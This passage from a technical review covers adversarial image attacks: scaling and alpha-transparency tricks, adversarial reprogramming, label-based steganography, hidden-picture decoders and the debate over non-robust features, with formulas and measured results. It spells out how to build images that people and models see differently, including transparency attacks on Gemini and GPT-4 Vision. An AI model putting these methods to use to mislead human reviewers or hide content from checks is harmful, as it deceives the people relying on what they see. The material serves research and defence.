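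A scaling attack also changes pixels at regular intervals, which produces sharp peaks at particular spatial frequencies. In the 896-pixel example, the peaks are at 224 or 448 cycles across the picture. *Decamouflage* (2020) counted peaks anywhere in the spectrum, but ordinary photographs can have peaks too. A defender who knows the model's input size can instead check only the frequencies where an attack would produce them.

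Quiring, Müller and Rieck compared these approaches in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023). For each of seven combinations of library and scaling method, they used 585 perturbed images that had produced the payload's class and stayed similar to the cover. They set each detector's threshold on half of the images, aiming for 1% false alarms, and tested the detector on the other half. The table gives average accuracy (guessing would score 50%). In the last column, the attack adds only a small black square to the shrunk picture.

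| Detector | Whole picture replaced | Small square added |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from expected peaks | 100% | 81.0% |
| Strength at expected peaks | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Comparison with a median-filtered copy | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Histogram after shrinking and enlarging | 98.9% | 50.4% |
| Comparison of small patches | 96.5% | 76.4% |
| Counting peaks anywhere (*Decamouflage*) | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The best detector raised no false alarms in tests where the attack replaced the whole picture, but each test included only about 290 untouched images. Its true false-alarm rate could still be close to 1%, which would mean thousands of false alarms for a service that receives a million pictures a day.

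The frequency detectors did worst against attackers who knew about them. When these attackers added decoy peaks, the best detector's accuracy fell to 62%, and the classifier still answered for the payload on 99% of the images. The decoys dulled the images somewhat but left their content recognisable.

Quiring and colleagues expect detectors that compare pixels directly to hold up better. Enlarging an image uses every pixel, so if shrinking reveals a wolf, enlarging the result will show the wolf too. The argument is convincing for a pixel-by-pixel comparison, but the histogram test failed because it ignores pixel positions. The 2023 study relied on this reasoning and on the earlier tests of the median filter, and ran no new attack on these detectors. The researchers recommend combining both kinds of detector and still using a safe scaling method.

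### Transparency layers

Transparency can also give the person and the model different images, without any shrinking. Besides red, green and blue values, some image formats, such as PNG, store a number for each pixel called alpha, which runs from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (fully opaque). A viewing program uses alpha to blend the pixel with the background, but many vision systems read only the colours.

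Xia and Chen (2025), in *AlphaDog*, examined 100 vision systems and found that 98 discard alpha. With $c$ for the stored grey value, $b$ for the background and $a$ for alpha, all between 0 and 1, the person sees

$$e = a\,c + (1 - a)\,b .$$

The model receives $c$. The attacker therefore stores the payload as $c$, chooses the cover as $e$, and solves for alpha. On a white background, where $b = 1$, the answer is

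$$a = \frac{1 - e}{1 - c} .$$

If a pixel's value is 0.2 in the payload and 0.8 in the cover, alpha is 0.25. No search is necessary, and a laptop can produce a large image in milliseconds. Xia and Chen report that all 6,500 of their test images succeeded. The attack is almost certain to work on systems that discard alpha, because the model receives an unaltered picture of the payload.

Alpha can't exceed 1 in this formula, so on a white background the cover must be at least as bright as the payload at every pixel. An attacker can arrange this by darkening the payload and lightening the cover. The attack works only on grey pictures, or on grey areas within colour ones, because red, green and blue would each need their own alpha and the format provides only one.

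The payload can also begin to show if the background isn't white. Take a second pixel where the cover is again 0.8 but the payload is 0.5, which makes alpha 0.4. On white, the two pixels look identical, but on the grey background of Apple's Preview program, about 0.59, they come out at 0.49 and 0.55. Xia and Chen suggest weakening the payload to make this less noticeable. They report that the images passed as normal in a test with 20 college-age participants, but that is a small group for a method that depends so much on the viewing program.

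The same trick works on multimodal models. In *Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Language and Vision-Based AI Systems*, Noever and McKee (2024) made an image that looked to people like a motorway from above, but that Gemini described as a mushroom cloud. In another example, people saw a rising share price and GPT-4 Vision reported a falling one. These are individual demonstrations without success rates. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) extends the method to video.

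Noever and McKee seem too pessimistic in arguing that a real fix would require retraining the models and changing how they represent pixels. A service can instead blend each picture with a background before the model reads it, as the other two systems in Xia and Chen's survey did. The service would have to use the same background as the person's viewing program, or check several, because an image can look like the cover on white and reveal the payload on dark grey.

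## Giving the classifier's labels a new meaning

In the attacks described so far, labels keep their ordinary meaning, so an answer of "wolf" indicates a payload showing a wolf. An attacker can also decide in advance that "ostrich" stands for the digit 9, or for part of a secret message. The classifier's answers then carry information about hidden content that fits none of its categories.

### Reprogramming a classifier

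Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, got six ImageNet classifiers to count squares and read handwritten digits without changing any of their weights. They call this adversarial reprogramming. A single fixed pattern, the adversarial program, produces the effect, and the attacker computes it as follows:

1. Assign an ImageNet label to each digit. The researchers used the first ten labels on the list, which include "white shark" and "ostrich" and have nothing to do with numbers.
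2. Place a digit, 28 pixels square, in the middle of an empty picture of the size the network accepts, such as 299 pixels square.
3. Fill the frame around the digit with the current program.
4. Run the result through the network and compute the error, counting the label assigned to that digit as the correct answer.
5. Use the gradient of the error to adjust the program, leave the network alone, and repeat with more digits.

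With $p$ for the digit in its empty picture, the network's input is

$$x' = p + \tanh(W \odot M) .$$

$W$ holds the numbers that the loop adjusts. $M$ is a mask, equal to 0 where the digit goes and 1 everywhere else, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, which is the range of pixel values these networks use. If $y$ is the digit and $h(y)$ the label assigned to it, the loop minimises

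$$-\log P\big(h(y) \mid x'\big) + \lambda \|W\|^2 ,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the network gives to that label. The second term discourages large values in $W$, which helps the program work on new digits.

The calculation is close to the one for universal perturbations, but where a universal "sea lion" perturbation has to produce the same label for any picture, a program has to produce a different label for each digit. Unlike in an ordinary targeted attack, the attacker doesn't need to know the answer beforehand. They can add a finished program to a digit that nobody has looked at and use the classifier's label to tell which digit it is.

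The table gives the accuracy on new examples for the six networks. Guessing would score about 10% on each task.

| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from 1 to 10 squares | 97.6% | 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled | 96.8% | 97.2% |
| Small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 58.6% | 69.1% |

The shuffled digits no longer look like anything in a photograph, yet accuracy hardly changed. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that reprogramming doesn't depend on the new task resembling the old one. That seems right for digits, because the same shuffle applies to all of them, so each digit remains a consistent pattern. The conference version of *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* reports that shuffling did lower accuracy on the small photographs, because the network could no longer use its ability to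 pick out local shapes.

### Why reprogramming needs a non-linear network

The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues can explain how a small perturbation changes a label, but it can't explain reprogramming. In a linear classifier, the score for a label is

$$s = v_p \cdot p + v_W \cdot W ,$$

where $v_p$ and $v_W$ are the weights on the digit's pixels and on the program's. Whatever the digit is, the program adds the same amount to the score. It can make "ostrich" more likely for every digit, but it can't change how the score depends on the digit.

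A non-linear step removes this limit. Suppose a unit adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. The program can push the total so far below zero that the unit outputs zero for every digit, or push it above zero so that the digit's contribution passes through to the next layer. By doing this to many units, the program can select which parts of the network respond to the digit.

Training also seems to matter, though the evidence is mixed. When Elsayed and colleagues tried to reprogram six networks with random weights to read digits, five reached only 10% to 45% accuracy, and the sixth reached 93%. They suggest that random networks may do badly for a simple reason, such as poorly scaled weights. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* gives this view some theoretical support. It proves that two-layer networks with random weights can be reprogrammed to arbitrarily high accuracy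 on certain simple artificial data, as long as the network is no wider than its input. It also proves that training on some kinds of data can make reprogramming fail. These networks and data are far simpler than an ImageNet classifier and its images, so the proofs show only that training isn't always necessary and doesn't always help.

Training a network on adversarial examples gave no protection. An Inception V3 network trained this way still classified 97.5% of the digits correctly, the same as the ordinary version. This is not very surprising, because such training prepares a network for small perturbations, while the program's frame can use the full range of pixel values.

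### Hiding the digit and the program in a photograph

Nobody could overlook a digit in a brightly patterned frame. Elsayed and colleagues therefore hid the digit and the program together in an ordinary ImageNet photograph. With $x$ for this cover and $\pi$ for a fixed random rearrangement of the pixels, the perturbed image is

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x + \alpha \tanh\big(\pi(p) + W \odot \pi(M)\big)\Big) .$$

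The rearrangement scatters the digit's pixels over the whole picture, and the program fills the gaps between them. Because tanh stays between -1 and 1, no pixel changes by more than $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ is the budget. The attacker then trains $W$ with the same loss as before.

The hidden version worked, but with lower accuracy. The conference version of the paper reports nine experiments on Inception V3 in which the program was smaller, fainter or hidden. Accuracy ranged from 77% to 96%, compared with 97.5% for the full frame. In the faint and hidden versions, the perturbation stayed below 3%, 6% or 10% of the pixel values. If those are percentages of the full range, they equal about 8, 15 and 26 levels out of 255, and the largest is well above the budgets in most of the other attacks. The 97% for shuffled digits applies only to the visible version.

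If the attacker replaces a hidden 3 with a hidden 7, the label changes without any change to the program, whereas in feature matching the car and dog pair needed a new optimisation for every payload. Replacing one handwritten 3 with another should not change the label, so the label identifies only the kind of digit. The researchers used the same photograph as the cover for every digit, so they did not test other covers. The program may rely on that photograph, and a new cover might need a new program.

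Reprogramming also meets the second condition for decoupling only loosely. The classifier labels the perturbed image "ostrich", but it would be unlikely to give a bare picture of a 9 that label. The label matches the payload only for someone who has the attacker's table of meanings. With the original photograph and the shuffling order, that person could also recover the digit by subtracting the photograph and putting the pixels back in place, though rounding and clipping would lose a little detail.

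Elsayed and colleagues worried mainly about theft of computing power. Someone could, for example, use a photo service's classifier to solve the picture puzzles that keep automated programs from opening accounts. The attacker only has to add a stored pattern to each picture, and the service does most of the computing.

### Sending a message as a series of labels

If the sender already knows the content, an ordinary targeted attack is enough, without a program. *Adversarial Embedding* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2019) uses such attacks to send messages. The sender turns the message into a series of digits, takes one cover image for each digit, and perturbs each image until a ten-category classifier gives it the label with that number. The recipient runs the images in order through an identical classifier to recover the digits. The classifier serves as the secret key, so the sender and recipient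 must share it securely beforehand. The word "hello" took eight images, and a random message of 100 letters and digits took 154.

A choice among ten labels carries $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. To fit more into each image, Ghamizi and colleagues designed an attack that controls the order of the top $k$ labels and not only the winner. For a classifier with $N$ labels, the capacity is

$$\log_2 \big( N (N-1) \cdots (N-k+1) \big) .$$

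With ten labels and an ordered top three, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possibilities, or $\log_2 720 \approx 9.49$ bits. Three separate images with one label each would carry slightly more, 9.97 bits, because a label can't appear twice in the same ranking but can repeat across images. The researchers' encoding is less efficient than the formula allows. For an ordered top two, they count an average of 5.7 bits out of a possible 6.49, because they start a new image whenever a digit repeats.

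The attack follows a mixture of gradients, with the most weight on the label that should come first and less on each label after it. It becomes much harder as $k$ grows. It succeeded on only 8 of 1,000 covers with seven labels, or about 19 bits, and on none with eight. A low success rate is less of a problem here than in other attacks, because the sender can choose any cover that works.

Ghamizi and colleagues also report a density of more than 10 bits per pixel with 10,000 labels, but they calculated it from the number of images a message would need if the attack always succeeded. Reaching that density in a 32-by-32-pixel image would require putting at least 750 labels in exactly the right order. They measured success rates only on the ten-label classifier, for up to seven labels.

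### JPEG compression and detection

To see whether the labels survive compression, the researchers tested 100 classifiers. The best of them kept the same label for up to 100% of images at JPEG quality 90, 95% at quality 75 and 72% at quality 50. These best results are relevant because a sender could run the same test before choosing a classifier. But if a long message uses 154 images, and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping its label, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 2,700. The sender would have to add redundancy to correct the errors.

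Two standard detectors did no better than chance at telling 154 perturbed images from 154 clean ones. Their AUC was 0.5, meaning they scored a random perturbed image above a random clean one only half the time. This is weak evidence of secrecy, because one detector looks for messages in the last binary digit of each pixel value and the other for statistical traces that such methods leave. Adversarial embedding works differently, so there was little for either to detect.

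An interceptor could also try to read the message with a different classifier. One with the same design but different training settings gave the intended label for 23.7% of the images, and none of the 100 others exceeded 37%. That is too low to read a message directly, but guessing would score 10%, so some information leaks. An interceptor might learn more by combining the answers of many classifiers, but the study did not include this test.

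### EAST

The same team, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, increased the capacity with a method called EAST (*Evasion Attack STeganography*), which reads an inner layer instead of the final labels. They remove the last layer of a trained classifier and treat each number in the layer below as a separate yes-or-no label, with 1 for a number above a threshold and 0 for a number below it. The sender perturbs the cover so that as many of these bits as possible match the message. With 410 bits, the message could in principle be a black-and-white payload image about 20 pixels square.

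At small budgets, though, hardly any of the message could be recovered. The table shows the average share of correct bits and the AUC of a detector trained to find hidden messages, for 1,024 bits in a 32×32-pixel image. Guessing would get 50% of the bits right.

| Budget (0-to-1 scale) | Correct bits | AUC, method unknown | AUC, method fully known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 49.0% | 0.57 | 0.75 |
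| 16/255 | 50.8% | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 52.6% | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 57.8% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 60.1% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 63.9% | 0.63 | 0.99 |

The paper describes the method as elusive and reliable, but it was not both at the same setting. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the detector performed poorly, and the recipient read the bits no more accurately than by guessing. Even at a budget of 1, which allows every pixel to take any value, more than a third of the bits were wrong. With the shorter message of 410 bits, average bit accuracy was 78.2% at a budget of 1 and 50.7% at 8/255.

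The method works better on larger pictures. On ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 8/255, 74.2% of 1,024 bits were correct, and the altered image was nearly identical to the original by a numerical measure. A detector still reached an AUC of 0.97 when its designers knew the method, but only 0.63 when they did not.

The researchers use Reed–Solomon codes, which add redundancy so that a recipient can repair wrong bits. They calculate that if a share $s$ of the message arrives correctly, a fraction $2s - 1$ of the message can be useful content, or about 496 of the 1,024 bits in the ImageNet case. This is probably too optimistic, because Reed–Solomon codes usually repair whole bytes. If a quarter of the bits are wrong at random, about nine bytes in ten contain an error, far more than the code can fix.

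The JPEG figures give the share of bits that compression left unchanged, not the share that matched the message. On ImageNet photographs, 80% of the bits stayed the same at both quality 90 and quality 50. If 74.2% matched the message before compression, and compression flips 20% of all bits at random, about 65% match it afterwards.

### Making the perturbation reversible

A message hidden in a picture can also hold the information needed to undo an attack. In *Reversible Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2018) wanted to let people upload photographs that automatic systems misread and later recover the originals. They perturb the photograph, then store the perturbation inside the perturbed image using reversible data hiding, a family of techniques that allow exact recovery of both the stored data and the original pixel values.

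A simple technique of this kind uses the most common pixel value, say 120. The program raises every value above 120 by one, which leaves no pixel at 121. Each pixel at 120 can then store one bit by staying at 120 or moving to 121. A recipient reads the bits and returns every pixel to its earlier value. Liu, Hou and colleagues used a more efficient method based on the same idea, then subtracted the recovered perturbation to get the original photograph.

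Storing the data changes the image a second time, which can weaken the attack. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the best of three attacks fooled VGG-16 99.4% of the time before the data was stored and 95.8% afterwards. Another attack's success rate fell from 98.8% to 84.2%, and the third's, at its smallest budget, fell from 48.5% to 28.4%. Larger perturbations take more data to describe, so storing that data damages the image more.

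A photograph's owner might want an authorised recogniser to recover the original while all others keep misclassifying it. With the 2018 method, anyone who knows how to extract the data can recover the original. To prevent this, the owner would have to encrypt the stored perturbation and give the key to the authorised recogniser. Recovery also depends on exact pixel values, so recompression by a social network would probably destroy the stored data.

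These attacks are untargeted and have no payload image. The picture that the software restores is the one people could see all along.

### Pictures that only the model recognises

*Hiding Visual Information via Obfuscating Adversarial Perturbations*, by Su, Zhou and colleagues, describes adversarial visual information hiding, a method for protecting face photographs stored on somebody else's computers. A person who opens a protected file sees a meaningless pattern, but the face recognition model still matches the file to the right person.

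With $p$ for the face photograph, $f$ for the recognition model's feature vector and $G$ for a second network that serves as the key, the protected image $x'$ minimises

$$\|f(x') - f(p)\|_2^2 + \lambda V(x') + \mu \|G(x') - p\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is the feature-matching objective of Sabour and colleagues, but without a cover image that the result must stay close to. Instead, $V$ measures how much the brightness of small blocks varies across the picture. Keeping it low removes outlines that would reveal the face. The last term ensures that the key network can turn the protected image back into the photograph.

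The feature vectors matched closely, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.994 on four face recognition models. Replacing all the stored photographs with protected ones changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. The method also worked on ordinary classifiers. Accuracy on small photographs stayed at 93.95% for VGG19 and fell from 95.53% to 95.28% for ResNet50.

This is a strong result for the match between model and payload, but it doesn't show the other half of decoupling, in which a person's judgement follows a cover image. The protected image has no cover, because nobody mistakes it for a photograph of something else. The result also shows that a feature match within one network doesn't require the image to look like any photograph.

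The method protects appearance better than identity. Because the feature vector barely changes, anyone who can use the recognition model and has photographs of likely people can still find out whose face it is. Recovering the original photograph is harder. Su and colleagues trained 16 key networks that differed only in their starting weights, and in their examples only the network used for protection could restore the face. They recommend changing keys often, because an attacker with many pairs of original and protected photographs made with the same key could train a network to undo the protection. The owner needs full access to the recognition model to use the method.

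### Networks trained to read hidden pictures

Reprogramming and adversarial embedding use networks that were not trained to read hidden content, but other researchers have trained networks to do this. In 2017 Shumeet Baluja trained one network to hide a full-size colour picture inside another picture and a second network to reveal it. HiDDeN, which Jiren Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2018, hides bits instead of pictures and damages the perturbed images during training so that the decoder learns to cope with noise. It can carry far less than Baluja's method, about 30 bits in a 128 × 128 pixel colour image.

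More recent systems perform a task on the hidden content without revealing it first. *Your Secrets Are Showing* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two. StegaVAR hides a video of a person's actions inside an ordinary video, and a network recognises the action directly from the combined video. AIRPNet hides a blurred or noisy private photograph, repairs it while it is still hidden, and lets the owner extract the improved picture afterwards.

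Both cases resemble decoupling, because a person sees the cover while the network's output depends on the payload. But the designers trained these networks to respond to hidden content, so their success isn't evidence that an ordinary classifier would. A trained decoder can also return a whole picture, while a reprogrammed classifier returns only one of ten labels for a hidden digit.

### One decoder for many hiding methods

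Systems like AIRPNet offer privacy on the assumption that someone without the right decoder can't see the hidden picture. To test this, Liu, Yu and colleagues trained HiNet, an openly available hiding system, in the usual way, then applied its decoder to images from ten other hiding systems. They did not train the decoder further or use any images from those systems beforehand.

The extracted pictures still showed traces of the cover, so the researchers measured whether a computer could identify the payload. They had a vision model search all the original payloads in the test for the closest match to each extracted picture. The test used 5,000 photographs from the COCO collection, apparently half of them as payloads, so a random guess would succeed about 0.04% of the time. The table shows how often the true payload came first. For the second column, the researchers trained the decoder on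 covers with stronger texture and payloads with weaker texture. For the third, they also doubled the weight of a training term that keeps the cover's coarse shapes unchanged.

| Hiding system | Ordinary training | Adjusted textures | Textures and coarse shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ectformer | 64.6% | 74.5% | 27.8% |
| URSMamba | 35.2% | 23.2% | 96.6% |
| EFCA-DIH | 31.0% | 57.9% | 70.0% |
| Universal deep hiding | 23.3% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
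| LiDiNet | 8.2% | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| StegMamba | 6.7% | 3.9% | 29.9% |
| StegTransX | 5.1% | 23.6% | 1.8% |
| StegFlow | 3.4% | 25.6% | 4.4% |
| StegFormer | 0.7% | 1.4% | 13.8% |
| Baluja's system | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.3% |

The rates range from 0.3% to 96.6%, so the title's claim that these systems are "surprisingly easy to attack" is true of some and doubtful for others. The adjustments help against one system and hurt against another, but an attacker could run all three decoders and look at the results. With this approach, the true payload came first at least 20% of the time for seven of the ten systems.

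The faintness of the perturbation doesn't explain the spread. StegFormer changes a typical pixel value by less than one level out of 255 and Baluja's system changes it by about 3.6, yet the ordinary HiNet decoder did equally badly on both. Liu, Yu and colleagues think the explanation is where the systems hide information. Most systems hide it mainly in middle and high spatial frequencies, and many of the same parts of HiNet's decoder reacted to images from different systems. This overlap remained when the researchers scrambled the positions of the wave patterns but kept their strengths, which suggests that the decoder responds to a shared mix of frequencies. They say the exact mechanism is still unknown.

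Success rates also varied widely when the researchers tried the other systems' decoders, ranging from 0.6% to 35.7% when averaged over the systems under attack. They call each decoder a "master key", though the term overstates how well the weakest ones worked.

A low retrieval rate does not prove safety. Even 0.6% is about 15 times the rate of guessing, and simple pictures were identified more often. With the texture-adjusted decoder, the vision model identified 22.4% of the logos and 13.5% of the sketches hidden by Baluja's system, though the candidate pictures were also different. Retrieval can succeed only if the original is among the candidates, and a real attacker may not have it. The extracted pictures are also poor copies, with a typical error of about 33 levels out of 255 even in the best case, on URSMamba. Liu, Yu and colleagues show examples in which people could easily recognise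 the subject, but they did not measure how often people succeed.

For AIRPNet, the true payload ranked first in 17% of cases with the ordinary decoder and 45% with the most effective one. This undermines AIRPNet's claim to privacy, because the attacker needed neither AIRPNet's decoder nor any examples of its output. The study did not attack StegaVAR, so it is still unknown whether hidden videos leak in the same way.

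Hiding a picture with one of these networks probably doesn't keep its content private. Su and colleagues' protected faces resisted unfamiliar keys better, perhaps because they optimised each image against one network, whereas a hiding system learns a general method that other systems may also learn. The usual remedy, encrypting the picture before hiding it, is hard to apply here because ordinary decryption needs every bit to be correct and these decoders return only approximate pixel values. Encryption would also remove the visible structure that StegaVAR and AIRPNet need in order to work on the hidden content.

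## What the classifier is responding to

Unlike a decoder, an ordinary classifier isn't trained to read hidden pictures, but it still answers "dog" when given a suitably perturbed photograph of a car. The perturbation may contain some of the patterns by which the classifier identifies real dogs, in which case the classifier has recognised something that people can't see. Or the perturbation may only push the image across the decision boundary, the border between images labelled "car" and images labelled "dog", in a direction that has nothing to do with dogs. The label is the same either way, and the attack loop doesn't distinguish the two because it follows any gradient that raises the dog score.

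### Predictive patterns that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that there is often something to recognise. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if its sign tends to agree with the label. It is non-robust if an attacker with a limited budget can reverse that agreement:

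$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{r}\; y\, f(x + r)\Big] < 0 .$$

Suppose a faint texture has an average strength of +0.01 in photographs of dogs and −0.01 in photographs of cars, with a standard deviation of 0.005 in each class, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Its sign alone would classify about 98% of the photographs correctly. Nobody would notice the texture. Increasing its strength by 0.02, or about 5/255, would change the typical car value to the typical dog value.

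Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over a texture that also predicts dogs. If an attacker adds that texture to a photograph of a car, the classifier mislabels the car as a dog because of a pattern that really is associated with dogs. On this view, adversarial examples exist because people and networks use different evidence, so removing errors from the networks won't eliminate them.

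### Training on labels that look wrong

The main experiment tests whether perturbations contain such patterns:

1. Train a classifier on ordinary photographs with correct labels.
2. Choose a target class for each training photograph.
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the classifier give the target label.
4. Relabel the photograph with the target class, so that a perturbed car might now carry the label "dog".
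5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels alone.
6. Test it on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In one version they drew them at random, so the visible contents of the pictures said almost nothing about the labels. In the other they followed a fixed rule, under which every car might become a "dog", so the visible contents consistently taught the wrong lesson. The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10 and from a restricted version of ImageNet:

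| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network scored well above the 10% that guessing gives on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must have exploited more than accidents of the first classifier. The images relabelled "dog" must have something in common with real photographs of dogs. The fixed rule gives stronger evidence of this, even though its scores are lower, because a network that learned only from the visible pictures would call every real car a dog and score close to zero. To reach 43.7%, the new network must have learned a good deal from the perturbations.

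The result with random targets could also come from changes that people would see if they were larger. An attack towards "dog" may make a car very slightly more doglike, and a network can pick up that faint trend over thousands of images. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that this could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. The fixed rule controls for this, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discussion and Author Responses*. A small perturbation can't outweigh the visible car, so the visible features still favour the wrong answer.

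Eric Wallace raised a different objection, that the new network might be copying the old one through its labels. Networks can learn a surprising amount from another network's mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the new network can't be copying weights, because the experiment also works between different architectures, and that copying useful features is what they claim happens. This seems right, though it makes the result a little less startling, because the first classifier already worked on real photographs and so must have had some useful cues. The new finding is that an attack writes some of those cues into the perturbation.

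A classifier can learn from a weak pattern repeated across a whole training set, even if most of each perturbation is meaningless. Training a classifier on perturbed images therefore does not measure how much of any single perturbation consists of such patterns.

### Nakkiran's counterexamples

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that change the label and teach a new network almost nothing about the target class. The idea is to fool one classifier $f$ while keeping ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, correct. All had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. If $y$ is the true label, $t$ the target and $\mathcal{L}$ the error, the attack minimises

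$$\mathcal{L}(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathcal{L}(f_i, x', y) .$$

A pattern that is actually associated with dogs should raise the dog score on all eleven networks, so the second term penalizes it. The perturbation therefore relies mostly on weaknesses specific to $f$.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10, moving every label to the next one on the list. The table compares an ordinary targeted attack with the new one at a budget of 8/255:

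| Measurement | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target label on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Target label on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After retraining: accuracy on correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After retraining: accuracy on shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The last row shows how often the retrained network gave an ordinary photograph the next label on the list, as it would if it had learned from the visible pictures. After Nakkiran's attack it did so three times out of four, which is why its accuracy on the correct labels fell below the 10% expected from guessing.

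Two perturbations can produce the same label with almost the same success rate on the attacked network, even if only one of them contains useful information about the target.

Nakkiran also made a toy problem with no subtle pattern to learn. Each image was all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could resist changes of up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. A deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was still robust after a single pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from overfitting rather than from a pattern in the images.

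In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that such examples exist and say they never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features. They also see the failure of Nakkiran's perturbations to transfer between networks as support for their account. In the original study, architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also more susceptible to adversarial examples computed on the first network. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend, since they transfer poorly and networks learn little from them.

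Engstrom and colleagues also say in their reply that networks trained under the fixed rule learn more from the hidden patterns than from the visible ones. Nakkiran's replication only partly supports this. It held when the attack limited the overall size of the perturbation (33.2% accuracy on correct labels against 27.3% on shifted ones), but when the attack limited the change to each pixel value, as in the table, the networks learned more from the visible patterns. The two sides agree on most of the facts, and most likely an ordinary attack finds a mixture of useful patterns and accidents.

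### Other tasks and architectures

Ilyas and colleagues made another training set by feature matching at the last inner layer of an ordinary classifier, using a randomly chosen cover for each payload. Each image still looked more like its cover but was labeled as its payload. Networks trained on these images classified ordinary photographs accurately, even when their architecture differed from that of the classifier used for matching, but they had almost no resistance to attacks.

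Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the patterns in such images are useful outside supervised learning (training on labelled data). They made images by the same method and used them to train networks on three tasks that need no labels: telling whether two altered pictures come from the same original, filling in missing patches, and removing noise. To measure how much each network had learned, they added a linear classifier on top and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained the same way on ordinary photographs.

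On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four training methods reached only 30.7% of its accuracy with ordinary photographs when it used images carrying the hidden patterns. With images matched on an attack-resistant network, which keep more of the patterns people can see, the lowest figure was 79.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that the hidden patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained on labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

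This is a serious limit on the useful-features account, but the title overstates it. The images came from a classifier trained on labels, so they kept the patterns that were useful for its task. A pattern can be good evidence that a photograph shows a dog but help little in filling in missing patches. A ratio of 0.307 is also probably above guessing, which would give less than 0.2 for any method that reaches 50% on ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues expect a "real" feature to be useful for many purposes, as shapes and colours are for people, which is a stricter standard than being predictive.

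They also questioned the claim that the data alone can make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on images matched to an attack-resistant network produced a fairly robust classifier. Under a stronger attack with a budget of 4/255, a network trained this way classified only about 12% of images correctly. So choosing the right training images doesn't seem to be enough, and part of the vulnerability probably lies in the networks.

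### A perturbation as a sum of training images

How can something that looks like noise teach a network what dogs look like? Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out an answer for a small network with one hidden layer and two classes. If $x_k$ are the training images, $y_k = \pm 1$ their labels and $t = \pm 1$ the target, the perturbation is

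$$r = \varepsilon\, t\, \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\big\|\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\big\|} ,$$

where the weights $\lambda_k$ are all positive and $\varepsilon$ limits the overall size of the perturbation. With dogs as +1 and cars as −1, a perturbation towards "dog" is a weighted sum of all the training photographs of dogs minus a weighted sum of all those of cars. It looks like noise because so many pictures overlap in it. No single dog stands out.

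The cover image doesn't appear in the formula, so in this simple setting every targeted perturbation is a universal one.

Kumano and colleagues then split the retrained network's decision into the parts due to the mislabelled visible pictures and to the perturbations. With random targets, the effects of the wrong labels tend to cancel out, while those of the perturbations add up. For a test image that is slightly similar to many training images, the perturbations' advantage grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of training images. The argument can fail for a test image that is very similar to only a few training images, because their wrong labels may dominate. The argument also covers perturbations added to random noise, from which a network can learn to classify photographs without training on any.

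The proof assumes that the training images, treated as lists of numbers, are nearly at right angles to one another, which is a strong condition for real photographs. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), by the same researchers, removes this assumption. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of training images, plus a small remainder, but the weights now depend on the cover image.

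The theory requires a very wide network, in which the number of hidden units grows with the square of the number of pixel values, although about 100 units were enough in experiments on artificial data. Networks as wide as the theory requires barely change their weights during training and behave almost linearly, unlike the deep networks in most attacks. The theory therefore explains how a network can learn from perturbations, but not how much of a perturbation on a deep network consists of useful patterns.

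### Features that share dimensions

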